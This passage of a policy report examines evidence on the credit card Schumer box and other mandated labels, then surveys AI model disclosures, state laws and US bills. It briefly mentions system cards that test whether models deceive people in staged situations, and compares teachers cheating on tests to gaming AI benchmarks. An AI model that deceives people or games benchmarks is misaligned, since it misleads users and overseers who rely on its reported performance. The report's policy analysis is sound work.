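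## Whether the box changes which card people choose and what they pay

Someone who reads the APR correctly may still keep the card they have, or choose another one for its airline miles. The most direct test of the box's effect on these choices would compare what people pay with and without it, but American issuers have had to include it with most card offers since 1989, so there is no current market without it. The remaining evidence comes from price differences between cards and from experiments with other financial disclosures, mostly outside the United States. This evidence suggests that a prominent interest rate changes little by itself, and that disclosures do more when they come just before a decision and give people an easy way to act.

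### Price gaps after decades of the box

If the box made it easy to find a cheap card, and most people used it that way, similar customers should pay similar rates. The CFPB's *Credit card data*, published in February 2024, compares 643 cards from 156 issuers in the first half of 2023. These were the median APRs for purchases:

| Credit score | 25 largest issuers | Smaller issuers |
|---|---|---|
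| 619 or less | 28.49% | 20.62% |
| 620 to 719 | 28.20% | 18.15% |
| 720 or more | 22.99% | 15.24% |

Someone who owes $5,000 all year would pay $400 to $500 more at a typical large issuer than at a typical small one. Large issuers also charged an annual fee on more of their cards (27%, compared with 9.5% for the others), so lower fees do not explain the difference. Part of it comes from a law that caps interest at federal credit unions at 18%, but small banks also tended to charge less than large ones. The medians do not account for rewards or service, so some customers may have had good reasons to choose a more expensive card.

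*Borrowing High versus Borrowing Higher* (Stango and Zinman, 2016) addresses some of these objections. It found that Americans' borrowing costs differed substantially even after controlling for borrower risk and card features. Lenders offered different APRs to similar people, and some people shopped around more than others. So many borrowers could probably have found a cheaper card, but the box had not led them to it.

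The gaps might have been larger without the box. Schumer told a Senate hearing in 2009 that competition had brought rates down after his law passed. Harvey objects that the Federal Reserve's interest rate also fell, that issuers kept making record profits, and that nobody can tell how much the law contributed.

A better comparison is a change in 1981, when the US government weakened enforcement of TILA for finance companies relative to banks. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) summarises an earlier study of this change by Stango and Zinman. Weaker enforcement had no effect on average rates, but people who tended to underestimate APRs then paid more at finance companies, relative to banks. The study covered instalment loans, and the change came before the box existed. Still, the result suggests that compulsory disclosure can protect the people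 who are worst at judging interest rates, even if the average price stays the same.

### Making the interest rate more prominent

Seira and colleagues also ran their own experiment with a large Mexican bank, covering 167,190 credit cards. The bank let them work only with its riskier customers, who paid average interest of 44% a year. Only 3% of those surveyed beforehand claimed to know their exact rate. In February 2011, the bank mailed one of seven messages to 77,175 customers chosen at random and sent nothing to the rest. One message, which went to 12,900 people, gave the customer's own interest rate in about 50-point type, roughly three times the size of the purchase APR in a Schumer box.

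The letter made almost no difference. A month later, these customers owed an average of 35 pesos less than the control group, or 0.2% of the average debt. The sample was large enough to show that an average reduction of more than about 1% was unlikely. The letter did not lead more people to close their accounts, and credit bureau records for a smaller sample showed no increase in new cards from other banks.

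The bank was among the five most expensive in Mexico. Customers could have saved around 1,800 pesos a year on average by moving their debt to the cheapest of the country's five largest banks. But the message gave them only their own rate, so they would have had to find the cheaper card themselves. Among people who already had a card from another bank, the message reduced debt by 525 pesos, or about 3%, in the first month. This was one of several subgroups the researchers examined, and the effect was less certain a month later, so it is only weak evidence that the message has more effect on people who already have an alternative.

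Some of the other messages had small effects, which disappeared within a month or two. A warning that people are often overconfident about paying off debt reduced what customers owed by about 0.7%. The bank used a picture of a thermometer to show some customers that they had a high risk of default compared with similar people, and their rate of late payment fell by about 8%. The bank congratulated others on their low risk, and their rate of late payment rose by about 7%. A good safety rating on an AI box might similarly make users less careful about checking the model's answers.

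The Mexican customers already had their cards and were not necessarily thinking about changing them. Ferman's *Reading the Fine Print* tested disclosure closer to a decision. A Brazilian card company offered 19,690 customers a plan to pay off their balance in 6 to 12 monthly instalments. Ferman randomly set the interest rate at 3.99%, 7.49% or 11.89% a month. The highest is an APR of about 143% by the American method. The placement of the rate also varied. Some advertisements had it only in a footnote, while others also printed it in large type.

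When the rate was in the footnote, about 4% of customers accepted the cheapest plan and about 2% accepted the most expensive, so customers were already responding to the price, perhaps because a higher rate also meant higher monthly payments. A 10% increase in the rate reduced acceptance by about 7% when it was in the footnote and 9% when it was in large type, a difference that could be due to chance.

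The exception was the 10% of customers whom the company classed as high-risk. Without the large type, they accepted the expensive plan about as often as the cheap one. The large type cut the share who accepted the expensive plan by about half, from 5.7% to 2.9%. Because the group was small, this kept only about 3 in every 1,000 customers overall from taking the plan.

Ferman also estimated how much this helped high-risk customers avoid default. In a separate experiment by the same company, taking a plan at 9.59% a month raised their chance of default within a year by about 12 percentage points. If the effect is the same at 11.89%, then reducing acceptance by 2.8 points lowers the group's default rate by

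2.8% × 12% ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

Among those who signed up, the company's choice of which plan to feature had a stronger effect. According to the published abstract of *Reading the Fine Print*, the share choosing a longer plan was 40 percentage points higher when the advertisement featured one. Schumer box rules keep advertising out of the table, but an issuer can still use the rest of the page to promote the product it prefers to sell.

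### Giving people something to do

Borrowers' mistakes are often hard to identify, because someone short of cash may have good reasons to take an expensive loan. Savings accounts provide a clearer test. *Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* (Adams, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) reports five trials with 124,000 savers at British banks and other savings providers. In most of the trials, customers could move to a nearly identical account that paid more interest at the same provider. Across all five, the average gain from switching was $190 in the first year.

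| What savers received | What the control group received | Increase in switching, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information on the front of the annual statement, usually including better rates | The ordinary statement | 1.9 |
| Better rates in a box on the back of a letter about a rate cut | The letter without the box | No detectable effect |
| A letter with better rates, a pre-filled switching form and a prepaid envelope | The same letter without the form or envelope | 9 |
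| An email or text message around the time of a rate cut | Only the earlier letter about the cut | 5.3 for email, 4.2 for text |
| A text message within a week of a rate cut | Only the earlier letter about the cut | 1.6 |

The form had the largest effect. Everyone in that trial received information about better rates, but only about 3% of those without the form switched, compared with 12% of those who received it. Most people who received the form still didn't switch, although they only had to sign it and mail it back.

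The trials used different customers, so comparisons within a trial are more reliable than comparisons between trials. In the first trial, showing the provider's own best rate increased switching by 2.9 points, but adding competitors' rates reduced the effect to 1.8. Adams and colleagues suggest that too much choice may have put people off. An AI box that showed competing models' error rates might have the same drawback.

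Emails worked best in the two weeks before a rate cut, although switching a few weeks earlier or later made little difference to the interest a saver earned. The deadline may have made switching harder to put off.

About 40% of the customers interviewed after the first two trials did not remember the statement or letter. More than half did not know that their provider offered a better rate on an equivalent account, although most of the disclosures were designed to tell them this. People also expected switching to take longer than it did. Those who moved to another account at the same provider reported spending about 15 minutes on it. Only about one in ten of the customers contacted agreed to an interview, and they were probably more interested in their savings than most, so awareness among all customers may be even lower.

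The best-known success comes from payday loans, small loans that American borrowers repay from their next pay cheque. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2010) worked with a national lender at 77 stores in 11 states. Staff normally handed over the cash in a plain company envelope, but on randomly chosen days they used envelopes printed with information about the cost of borrowing.

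One version compared the APR of a typical payday loan, 443%, with 16% for a credit card and 18% for a car loan. Another gave the dollar cost of borrowing $300. A payday loan cost $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, while a credit card cost $2.50 and $15. A third version showed how many times people typically renewed a loan before paying it back.

Over the next four months, people who received the dollar figures were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow from the lender in a given pay cycle, an 11% drop. They also borrowed $55 less per pay cycle on average, compared with $38 less for people who got the APR envelope and $28 less for those who got the one about renewals. Seira and colleagues cite a later version of the study, in which the dollar figures reduced borrowing by 5.4 percentage points and the APR comparison had no effect. The evidence for showing dollar amounts is therefore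 stronger than the evidence for showing a clearer APR.

This is probably because the dollar figures gave borrowers a total they might not have worked out themselves. A $45 fee seems small beside a $300 loan, and people who renew the loan every two weeks may never add up the fees. But the envelope also compared the loan with a credit card, so the experiment cannot show which feature mattered most. Many payday borrowers cannot get a credit card or have used up their limit, so they may have had no cheaper loan to switch to. They could still borrow less next time, and they received the envelope when they might be back within weeks.

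*Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, notes a serious limitation of the experiment: the lender cooperated and did not try to counteract the message, but it might if a law made the envelopes compulsory.

These results suggest that an AI box would have more effect if it appeared when someone was choosing a subscription or a company was renewing a contract than if it were always available behind a link. A monthly price in dollars would also be easier to act on than a price per million units of text. Switching models may be simple for someone who only asks occasional questions, but a company that has built software around one model needs more than a pre-filled form to switch.

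### One box for readers with different needs

Even a reader who acts on the box has to know which row matters to them. Suppose that one card charges 28% with no annual fee, and another charges 18% with an annual fee of $94, the average fee among small issuers that charge one. The cheaper card depends on how much the customer owes:

| Average debt over the year | Card at 28%, no annual fee | Card at 18%, $94 annual fee |
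|---|---|---|
| None, with every bill paid in full | $0 | $94 |
| $940 | $263 | $263 |
| $5,000 | $1,400 | $994 |

Someone who pays in full would do better with the higher-APR card, but someone who owes $5,000 would lose about $400 a year by choosing it. No order of rows can suit both, and an overall score would have to assume a certain amount of debt.

People may also be wrong about which kind of customer they will be. When Seira and colleagues asked Mexican cardholders to predict whether their debt would rise or fall over the next few months, about half were wrong, and roughly three-quarters of those were too optimistic. In a later survey, customers thought on average that minimum payments would clear their debt in 13 months, but the bank's records implied 27. Someone who wrongly expects to pay in full has little reason to look at the interest rate, however clearly the box presents it.

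The field experiments support Harvey's criticism that the box ignores differences between consumers. In Ferman's experiment, prominent interest rates changed the choices of high-risk customers but not of others, and Bertrand and Morse found stronger effects among borrowers without a college education. In both, an average would understate the benefit to a group that may need the most help. The results do not show that issuers should design different boxes by race or gender, which Harvey would allow. A calculator that uses the customer's own spending and debt could give a more relevant answer, and every issuer could still use the same table.

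The problem is greater for AI because its measures have no common unit like the dollar. A user cannot add a model's error rate in medicine to its score in programming the way a cardholder can add interest and fees to get a yearly cost, and the same person may use one chatbot for both subjects. A business can test several models on samples of its own work, which would be more informative than a general score, but most individual users are unlikely to do this.

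### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider consider such failures typical of mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* and their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to identify the right information, sellers have to present it properly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. A failure at any step can make the rest useless.

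Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think simpler forms will solve the problem, because a complicated decision remains complicated when the form is short. Readers also face so many disclosures, from privacy notices to medical consent forms, that nobody has time for all of them, even though each may take only a few minutes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people would rather have advice than data, and that lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it is cheap and provokes less opposition than stronger rules.

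According to Harvey, Schumer first wanted a national cap on credit card interest rates. In a 1986 NBC News poll, Americans supported a limit by 74% to 20%, even if it made credit much harder to get. Schumer did not have the votes in Congress, so he turned to disclosure instead. Harvey also faults Congress for relying on anecdotes and weak studies when it later revised the rules.

The British trials fit the argument about too many disclosures. Adams and colleagues suggest that when people expect little benefit from reading such letters, they ignore even the useful ones. Each new disclosure requirement can therefore make the existing ones less effective. In its review of the Mexican experiment, Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes Truth in Lending laws as "celebrating half a century of failure".

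That experiment alone does not justify the conclusion of "failure". It tested letters to one bank's existing customers, not the effect of having no standard APR. Without a common formula, even a careful shopper would have trouble comparing two loans, and the evidence from 1981 suggests that weaker enforcement hurt some borrowers.

A small effect may also justify a small cost. Seira and colleagues make this point about their letters, although they doubt that such disclosures will change the market much. Bertrand and Morse likewise weigh their 11% reduction in payday borrowing against the low cost of printing envelopes, but they don't claim that disclosure is enough on its own. A cheap AI box could be worth having if it helped a few buyers, but not if legislators accepted it in place of a safety requirement they would otherwise have passed.

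### Careful shoppers and comparison sites

A common reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that the box can work even if few people read it. If enough careful customers leave an expensive issuer, it may have to cut its rate for everyone, including people who never look at the box. This works only if the issuer can't offer careful customers a better deal while charging everyone else more.

To protect other customers, careful shoppers must also care about the same figures. This is doubtful for credit cards, because many careful shoppers probably pay their bills in full and look for low fees or generous rewards. They give issuers little reason to lower the APR, which matters to people who carry a balance. The large gaps that Stango and Zinman found between the rates similar borrowers pay also suggest that shopping around mostly helps the people who do it.

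An AI developer might face more pressure of this kind if it sold the same model to both individuals and large companies, since a bank's demand for fewer errors could improve the product for everyone. But the bank would have less reason to push for things that matter only to other users, such as how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

Alternatively, someone else could read the boxes and tell people which card to choose. Schumer discovered the demand for ready-made comparisons before his box existed. In 1985, his staff spent weeks phoning banks to compile a list of cards with low interest rates. Harvey recounts that Schumer mentioned the list on a morning television show and then reported receiving about 40,000 letters asking for a copy.

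Standard figures make such lists much easier to produce. A comparison website can sort hundreds of cards by APR and ask whether a visitor carries a balance before recommending one. This would solve much of the problem that readers have different needs. The CFPB also collects card terms from more than 150 issuers every six months and publishes the data for consumers and researchers.

But the CFPB warns that card companies pay incentives to comparison sites, which might lead the sites to promote expensive cards over cheaper ones. Small issuers may not appear in an online search at all, and most do not have to take part in the agency's survey. A customer who uses a comparison site carefully could therefore still miss the cheapest card.

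Sites that rank AI models could use a standard box in the same way if the law required developers to publish the figures in a form that software can read. A site that earned commissions from developers would have a similar conflict of interest. Any site would also have to decide how much weight to give each test, so even an independent one could recommend the wrong model to someone whose work differed from the tasks in its ranking.

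## How sellers respond to a compulsory label

The field experiments on loans and savings accounts measured what customers do with better information, but they were too limited to show how sellers would react if a law required that information across a whole market for years. A bank that has to print its interest rate in large type can lower the rate, as supporters of the box hope. But it can also offset the lower rate by raising a fee that customers are likely to overlook, so that the figure in the box improves while the card costs as much as before. Evidence from credit cards, restaurants and food suggests that sellers do some of both.

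### Costs outside the headline rate

Shortly before the 2009 reforms, Americans with poor credit paid more in card fees than in interest. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, covers about 160 million accounts at eight large banks. Between April 2008 and January 2010, cardholders with credit scores below 620 paid 20.6% of their debt per year in interest and 23.3% in fees. The most prominent figure in the box, the purchase APR, therefore reflected less than half of what they paid.

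Issuers had to disclose the main fees, but a late fee matters only to someone who expects to pay late, and probably few people apply for a card expecting to. Agarwal et al. quote a Senate statement in which a colleague of Schumer's recalled him calling this "trip-wire pricing". Much of the money covered losses, because banks wrote off 30.8% of this group's debt per year. Even so, the banks made a profit on these customers of 7.9% of their debt, more than on any other group.

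The box itself also became more complicated. Frank (2010), in *Numbers Game*, a report for the Center for Responsible Lending, an American consumer group, counted the figures in it. For each of the 25 largest issuers, Frank took the offer that it mailed most often in a given month and counted every separate rate, fee and time limit. The average rose from 13 in November 1999 to 33 in May 2009, which made the box about 2.5 times as complex by this measure. By May 2010, after most of the Credit CARD Act had taken effect, the average had fallen to 25.5. These are the rounded averages by type:

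| Type of figure | November 1999 | November 2009 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRs and their conditions | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Penalty fees | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Other fees | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Penalty fees multiplied largely because issuers began charging different amounts for small, medium and large balances. Frank blames the issuers for the complexity. In most years, the most complicated offer had six to eight times as many figures as the simplest, although the same rules applied to both.

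So the law did not force banks to complicate their cards. It is unclear whether the box encouraged them to, because Frank had no cards without a box for comparison, and banks might have added the same fees anyway. Some of the growth may have come from the APRs that the Federal Reserve Board added to the table in 2000, since about 12 of the 20 extra figures appeared between 1999 and 2004. Some issuers may also have adopted the Board's redesigned table early, which would explain part of the later fall.

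Frank also argues that people can weigh only about seven figures at once. That number comes from research on short-term memory, but a reader can look back at a table. The count is consistent with banks moving costs into less visible terms. However, it is weak evidence that the box caused this, and it does not measure what customers paid.

### Limiting a fee instead of disclosing it

In the Credit CARD Act of 2009, Congress limited some fees directly and also required a new notice about repayment on monthly statements. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. From August 2010, a late fee generally could not exceed $25, or $35 if one of the customer's previous six payments had also been late.

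The Act did not cover small-business cards, so Agarwal and colleagues used them as a comparison group. Fees and interest on consumer and small-business cards had followed similar trends before the Act, so the Act probably caused the gap that opened in 2010.

Over-limit fees on consumer cards fell almost to zero. Banks mostly still let people exceed their limits but stopped charging them for it. Late fees fell by less, and part of that reduction disappeared as more customers paid late a second time and owed the $35 fee. Overall, the Act reduced fees by 1.6% of the amount borrowed per year, and by 5.3% for people with credit scores below 660. Applied to all American credit card debt at the time, this gives an annual saving of

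$744 billion × 1.6% ≈ $11.9 billion.

Critics had predicted that banks would make up for the lost fees by raising interest rates. In theory, banks should do this if competition has already pushed the total price of a card down to its cost, or if customers take every fee into account and would therefore accept a higher rate in exchange for lower fees. Agarwal and colleagues found no increase in interest rates and no reduction in credit limits. This suggests that many customers had not considered the fees when they chose a card.

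The estimate has a wide margin of error, so for people with low credit scores, higher interest could have offset as much as 61% of the savings. The researchers also had only about two years of data from after the Act, so they could have missed slower changes, such as new kinds of fees. Banks do sometimes recover lost revenue. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which banks made up elsewhere about 30% of what they lost to a cap on the fees merchants pay for debit card purchases.

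The repayment notice had a much smaller effect. It listed the cost of paying only the minimum each month and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months. The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether those customers would otherwise have paid less or more. Even if they would have paid nothing, the notice saved cardholders at most $57 million a year, or about 0.5% of the savings from the fee limits.

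The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of disclosure. The notice dealt with repayment, not fees, and many people who managed their accounts online never saw it. It also reached people after they had chosen a card, whereas the box is shown before they choose. But to benefit from the notice, people had to read it and have money to spare for a larger payment, while the fee limits also helped people who never read their statements.

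### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Some labels are meant to improve the product itself. The best-known example is the restaurant hygiene grade, which Loewenstein and colleagues treated as a model of successful disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post a letter grade from their health inspection in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but the results had not been displayed. Each city could choose whether to adopt the rule, and most did within a year.

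Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the grades were introduced. They estimated that the grades raised scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before the grades, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. They found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of this reduction, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants had become cleaner.

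The finding about illness was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have introduced restaurant grades since the study appeared in 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues began to doubt the finding while planning their own trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area.

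They found that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history a few years before the grades were introduced. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region, probably in large part because egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995, after the peak. Jin and Leslie also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties the outbreak had not affected.

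Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had changed its policy at the time, but the method still produced an "effect" of about the same size. In Orange County, which borders Los Angeles, the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

In their reply to the critique, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness declined in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not statistically significant, but suggest that the grades may have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider this implausible. If the benefits had spread from Los Angeles, they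 should have appeared there first and reached other counties gradually. But the method detects the same drop throughout the region in the first three months of 1998, although inspectors needed much longer to grade Los Angeles County's more than 20,000 restaurants.

The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, so there is no good evidence that the Los Angeles grades prevented illness, though they may have had a smaller effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

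There is separate evidence that diners respond to hygiene ratings. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. After Yelp began showing hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy from them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one, so at least some seem to have improved.

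### Warning labels and new recipes

Chile requires a "high in" label on packaged food that exceeds set limits for calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat. Manufacturers can avoid the label by changing the recipe. *The Food Labeling Modernization Act of 2026*, a summary of a US bill by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, reports that the share of products above at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after Chile's law took effect. The Center is an advocacy group that supports similar labels. The figures come from a before-and-after study, and Chile also restricted food marketing and sales in schools, so the labels may not account for the whole drop.

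Manufacturers also began to use more non-sugar sweeteners, which do not trigger a warning. Adults who want to cut down on sugar may welcome this, but CSPI cites health guidance against these sweeteners for children. The US bill would therefore add a separate warning for them, though this would make the label longer, as the added rows did with the Schumer box.

A fixed limit gives manufacturers little reason to do more than the minimum. *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (Bovay, 2024) cites research which found that food makers adjusted their recipes to stay just under the limits that trigger a warning label. Another study found that many refrigerators only just meet the energy-use requirement for Energy Star, an American label for efficient products. Such changes can still be worthwhile, since a small cut in sodium across thousands of products may do more good than a large cut in a few.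 But the warning doesn't help shoppers choose between two foods that both fall under the limits, which can still differ a great deal.

### When a label improves the product

Bovay's own study of salmonella in American chicken plants shows that the effect of a rating depends heavily on its design. From 2006, government inspectors tested one randomly chosen carcass from the processing line on each of 51 operating days. Plants with 6 or fewer positive samples were in Category 1, those with 7 to 12 were in Category 2, and those with 13 or more were in Category 3.

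At first, the US Department of Agriculture did not publish the ratings. In March 2008, it began naming the plants in Categories 2 and 3, and the rate of positive samples fell by about 55%. Shoppers probably did little to cause the drop, because chicken from one plant may reach them under several brands. The plants' direct customers are mostly grocery chains, restaurants and distributors, which know where their chicken comes from and can switch suppliers.

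In July 2011, the department made Categories 1 and 2 harder to reach and stopped naming the plants in Category 2. Middling plants improved, but the worst ones deteriorated, and the overall rate of positive samples rose by about 140%. If nothing else had changed, this rise would have wiped out the earlier gain, since 0.45 × 2.4 = 1.08. Bovay suggests that some plants stopped trying because the new limits seemed out of reach. But he had data only on test results, not on what the plants did, and the department had changed the limits and the naming rule at the same time.

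Plants also seem to have made less effort once they knew their category. Before the department published names, plants that had already missed a limit did worse on the remaining samples in the set. There was some evidence that plants already certain to meet the limit did worse too. Bovay proposes publishing the actual test result, so that every positive sample counts, or penalising the worst plants. But many people find a category or letter grade easier to understand than a number.

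The chicken plants had an advantage over many other sellers because they could change what inspectors measured. A hospital's death rate depends partly on how ill its patients are when they arrive. Bovay cites research which found that hospitals responded to published ratings by focusing on healthier patients and neglecting the sickest. Schools similarly found ways to leave out weak students' scores, and some teachers cheated on standardised tests, a problem that has a close parallel in AI benchmarks. The chicken plants had less opportunity to skew their results because inspectors chose the carcasses at random.

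An independent inspector can still be too lenient. Los Angeles restaurants receive a score out of 100 but display only a letter, and 90 points are enough for an A. For 11 types of violation, the inspector decides whether to deduct two points or four. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, found that inspectors were 28% to 40% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when a restaurant was close to the cutoff for a better grade. In inspections where this choice could affect the grade, manipulation probably improved it 27% of the time.

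The county tried to correct this in 2017 by deducting three extra points from any restaurant with more than one four-point violation, which gave inspectors a new reason to avoid recording a second one. Makofske (2025) estimates in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the extra penalty put a restaurant's grade at risk. The inspectors who responded most strongly to the cut-offs were generally stricter than their colleagues, so carelessness does not explain their behaviour. They may have thought it unfair that a single violation could cost a restaurant its A. If restaurants had to display the score itself, a two-point difference would seldom matter so much, and inspectors would have less reason to adjust it.

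## What AI developers publish now and the short formats proposed

AI developers mostly write their own disclosures, whereas government inspectors rate restaurants and chicken plants. The largest developers publish a great deal about their models, and laws increasingly require them to. These documents are still very different from a summary box, because developers choose which tests to report and how to present the results. Proposals from Congress and industry would shorten and standardise the documents, but most list topics and leave the harder choices about units and layout to an agency or the developers.

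### From six pages to more than 200

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long, and its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 200 pages. Both cards report whether the models refuse harmful requests, whether they deceive people in staged situations, and how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 is about 60 pages long. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, about three weeks after it released the model, and that card was only six pages long.

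Google's six-page card is easier to read than a 200-page one, but outside experts complained that it contained too little about safety testing to be useful. A reader comparing the three companies has to look for a test that appears in all three documents, and even then the developers may have run it with different settings.

Two of these companies opened websites with shorter summaries in 2025. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has an overview of each model, with headings such as release date, acceptable uses and knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), followed by a summary of the safety tests. At launch, OpenAI's safety evaluations hub gave scores in four areas: refusing harmful requests, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, avoiding factual errors, and obeying the right instruction when two conflict.

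These pages are the closest developers have come to a summary box. But each company picked its own headings and can change them at any time, so the pages are much more helpful for comparing one Claude model with another than for choosing between Claude and GPT.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in the previous edition, though the researchers changed the questions between editions. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle. A company earns a point for disclosing a fact, good or bad, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

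### What laws require developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output (such as text or images), the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage such risks.

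The law therefore sets a list of topics, which could serve as rows in a summary box, but not units or a layout. One developer can describe its risk results in a paragraph and another in a table of scores, and either can put everything inside a long system card.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the Illinois bill differs mainly by requiring independent audits. Audits could make the entries more trustworthy, but they would not make them easier to compare unless the auditors used common measures.

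The European Union has gone further in standardising the entries, though mostly for officials and companies that build on the models. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for these readers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code includes a Model Documentation Form with fixed rows and, in some places, fixed units. For example, developers enter the energy used in training in megawatt-hours and the computing power as a number of operations.

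This form uses precise units where a developer can look up the answer or estimate it from its own records, but it has no row for how often a model makes mistakes or how it performs in safety tests, which would interest most buyers. Developers who sign the code do not have to publish the form, although the code encourages them to consider doing so. The AI Act does require them to publish a summary of their training data, for which the Commission provides a template.

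### The bills in Congress

The most detailed American plan for a short format is H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, one year to write disclosure rules for foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses, and any model with more than 10 million monthly users, even a fairly small one. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

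Under the bill, developers would post a version for consumers on their own websites, in a "human-readable and consumer-friendly format". The FTC would display similar information for all models on a single page, in a format that software can read, so a comparison site could collect every model's entry. Sensitive details would go only to the FTC.

A company that builds its own model on another developer's would link to that developer's page and disclose any significant changes it made. This could help people who use a bank's or an airline's chatbot and have never heard of the underlying model. Developers could redact details for security reasons, but they would have to mark each redaction and briefly justify it.

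The bill's list of contents is too long for one page. It has eight groups of information, including the sources and composition of the training data, the model's intended purposes and limitations, its supported languages and the computing power behind it. One group covers test results and precautions in areas where wrong or harmful answers are especially risky. The bill names twelve of these:

- medicine and health
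- biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons
- national security
- cybersecurity
- critical infrastructure
- elections
- law enforcement
- loans and housing
- education
- employment and hiring
- public services
- vulnerable groups, including children and older people

One result per area would fill as many rows as the whole Schumer box. Some areas would need more than one, since refusing to discuss nuclear weapons is a good result for a model, but refusing to discuss health may just be unhelpful. The FTC would have to decide what to put in the consumer version and what to leave to the fuller one.

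The FTC would also have to let developers comply with "some or all" of the Act by including the information in a larger document, such as a system card. If it let them do this for the consumer version too, they might never publish anything short. The FTC could avoid this by allowing system cards only for the background details.

The READ AI Models Act, H.R. 6461, takes a voluntary approach. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the version that went to a committee vote in June, would have NIST run a pilot programme to develop a template for documenting AI models. The suggested entries include the developer's name and place of incorporation, release date, knowledge cutoff, languages, terms of service, and evaluation results on unlawful bias and public safety.

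Another entry is the "model specification", which the bill defines to include the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training. All of that is too long for a box, so the bill allows a link.

NIST would have to make the template modular, so people could choose the sections they need. A hospital and a bank could then ask for different details, which would partly address the problem of readers having different needs. But a modular template would also let a developer skip an awkward section. The Schumer box avoids this by letting an issuer omit a row only if it does not apply.

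The bill has two features that could help the other proposals. NIST would have to suggest relevant measures or benchmarks for each part of the template, so developers might start reporting results in the same units. Within a year of starting the pilot, NIST would also have to report to Congress on whether it had been effective. By contrast, the Federal Reserve Board did not begin its main consumer testing of the Schumer box until 17 years after the first tables appeared.

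A third bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is mainly about catastrophic risk. It would require developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, with contents similar to those of California's reports. The report would have to be machine-readable, which the bill describes as a way to help people verify claims about a model. A Commerce Department official for AI security could set a standard format but would not have to. Large developers would also have to publish a short summary of a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

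Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a lead sponsor of both the voluntary template bill and the FRONTIER Act. The template is meant to be read by people choosing a model for their workplace, while the FRONTIER Act's intended readers are mostly officials and auditors.

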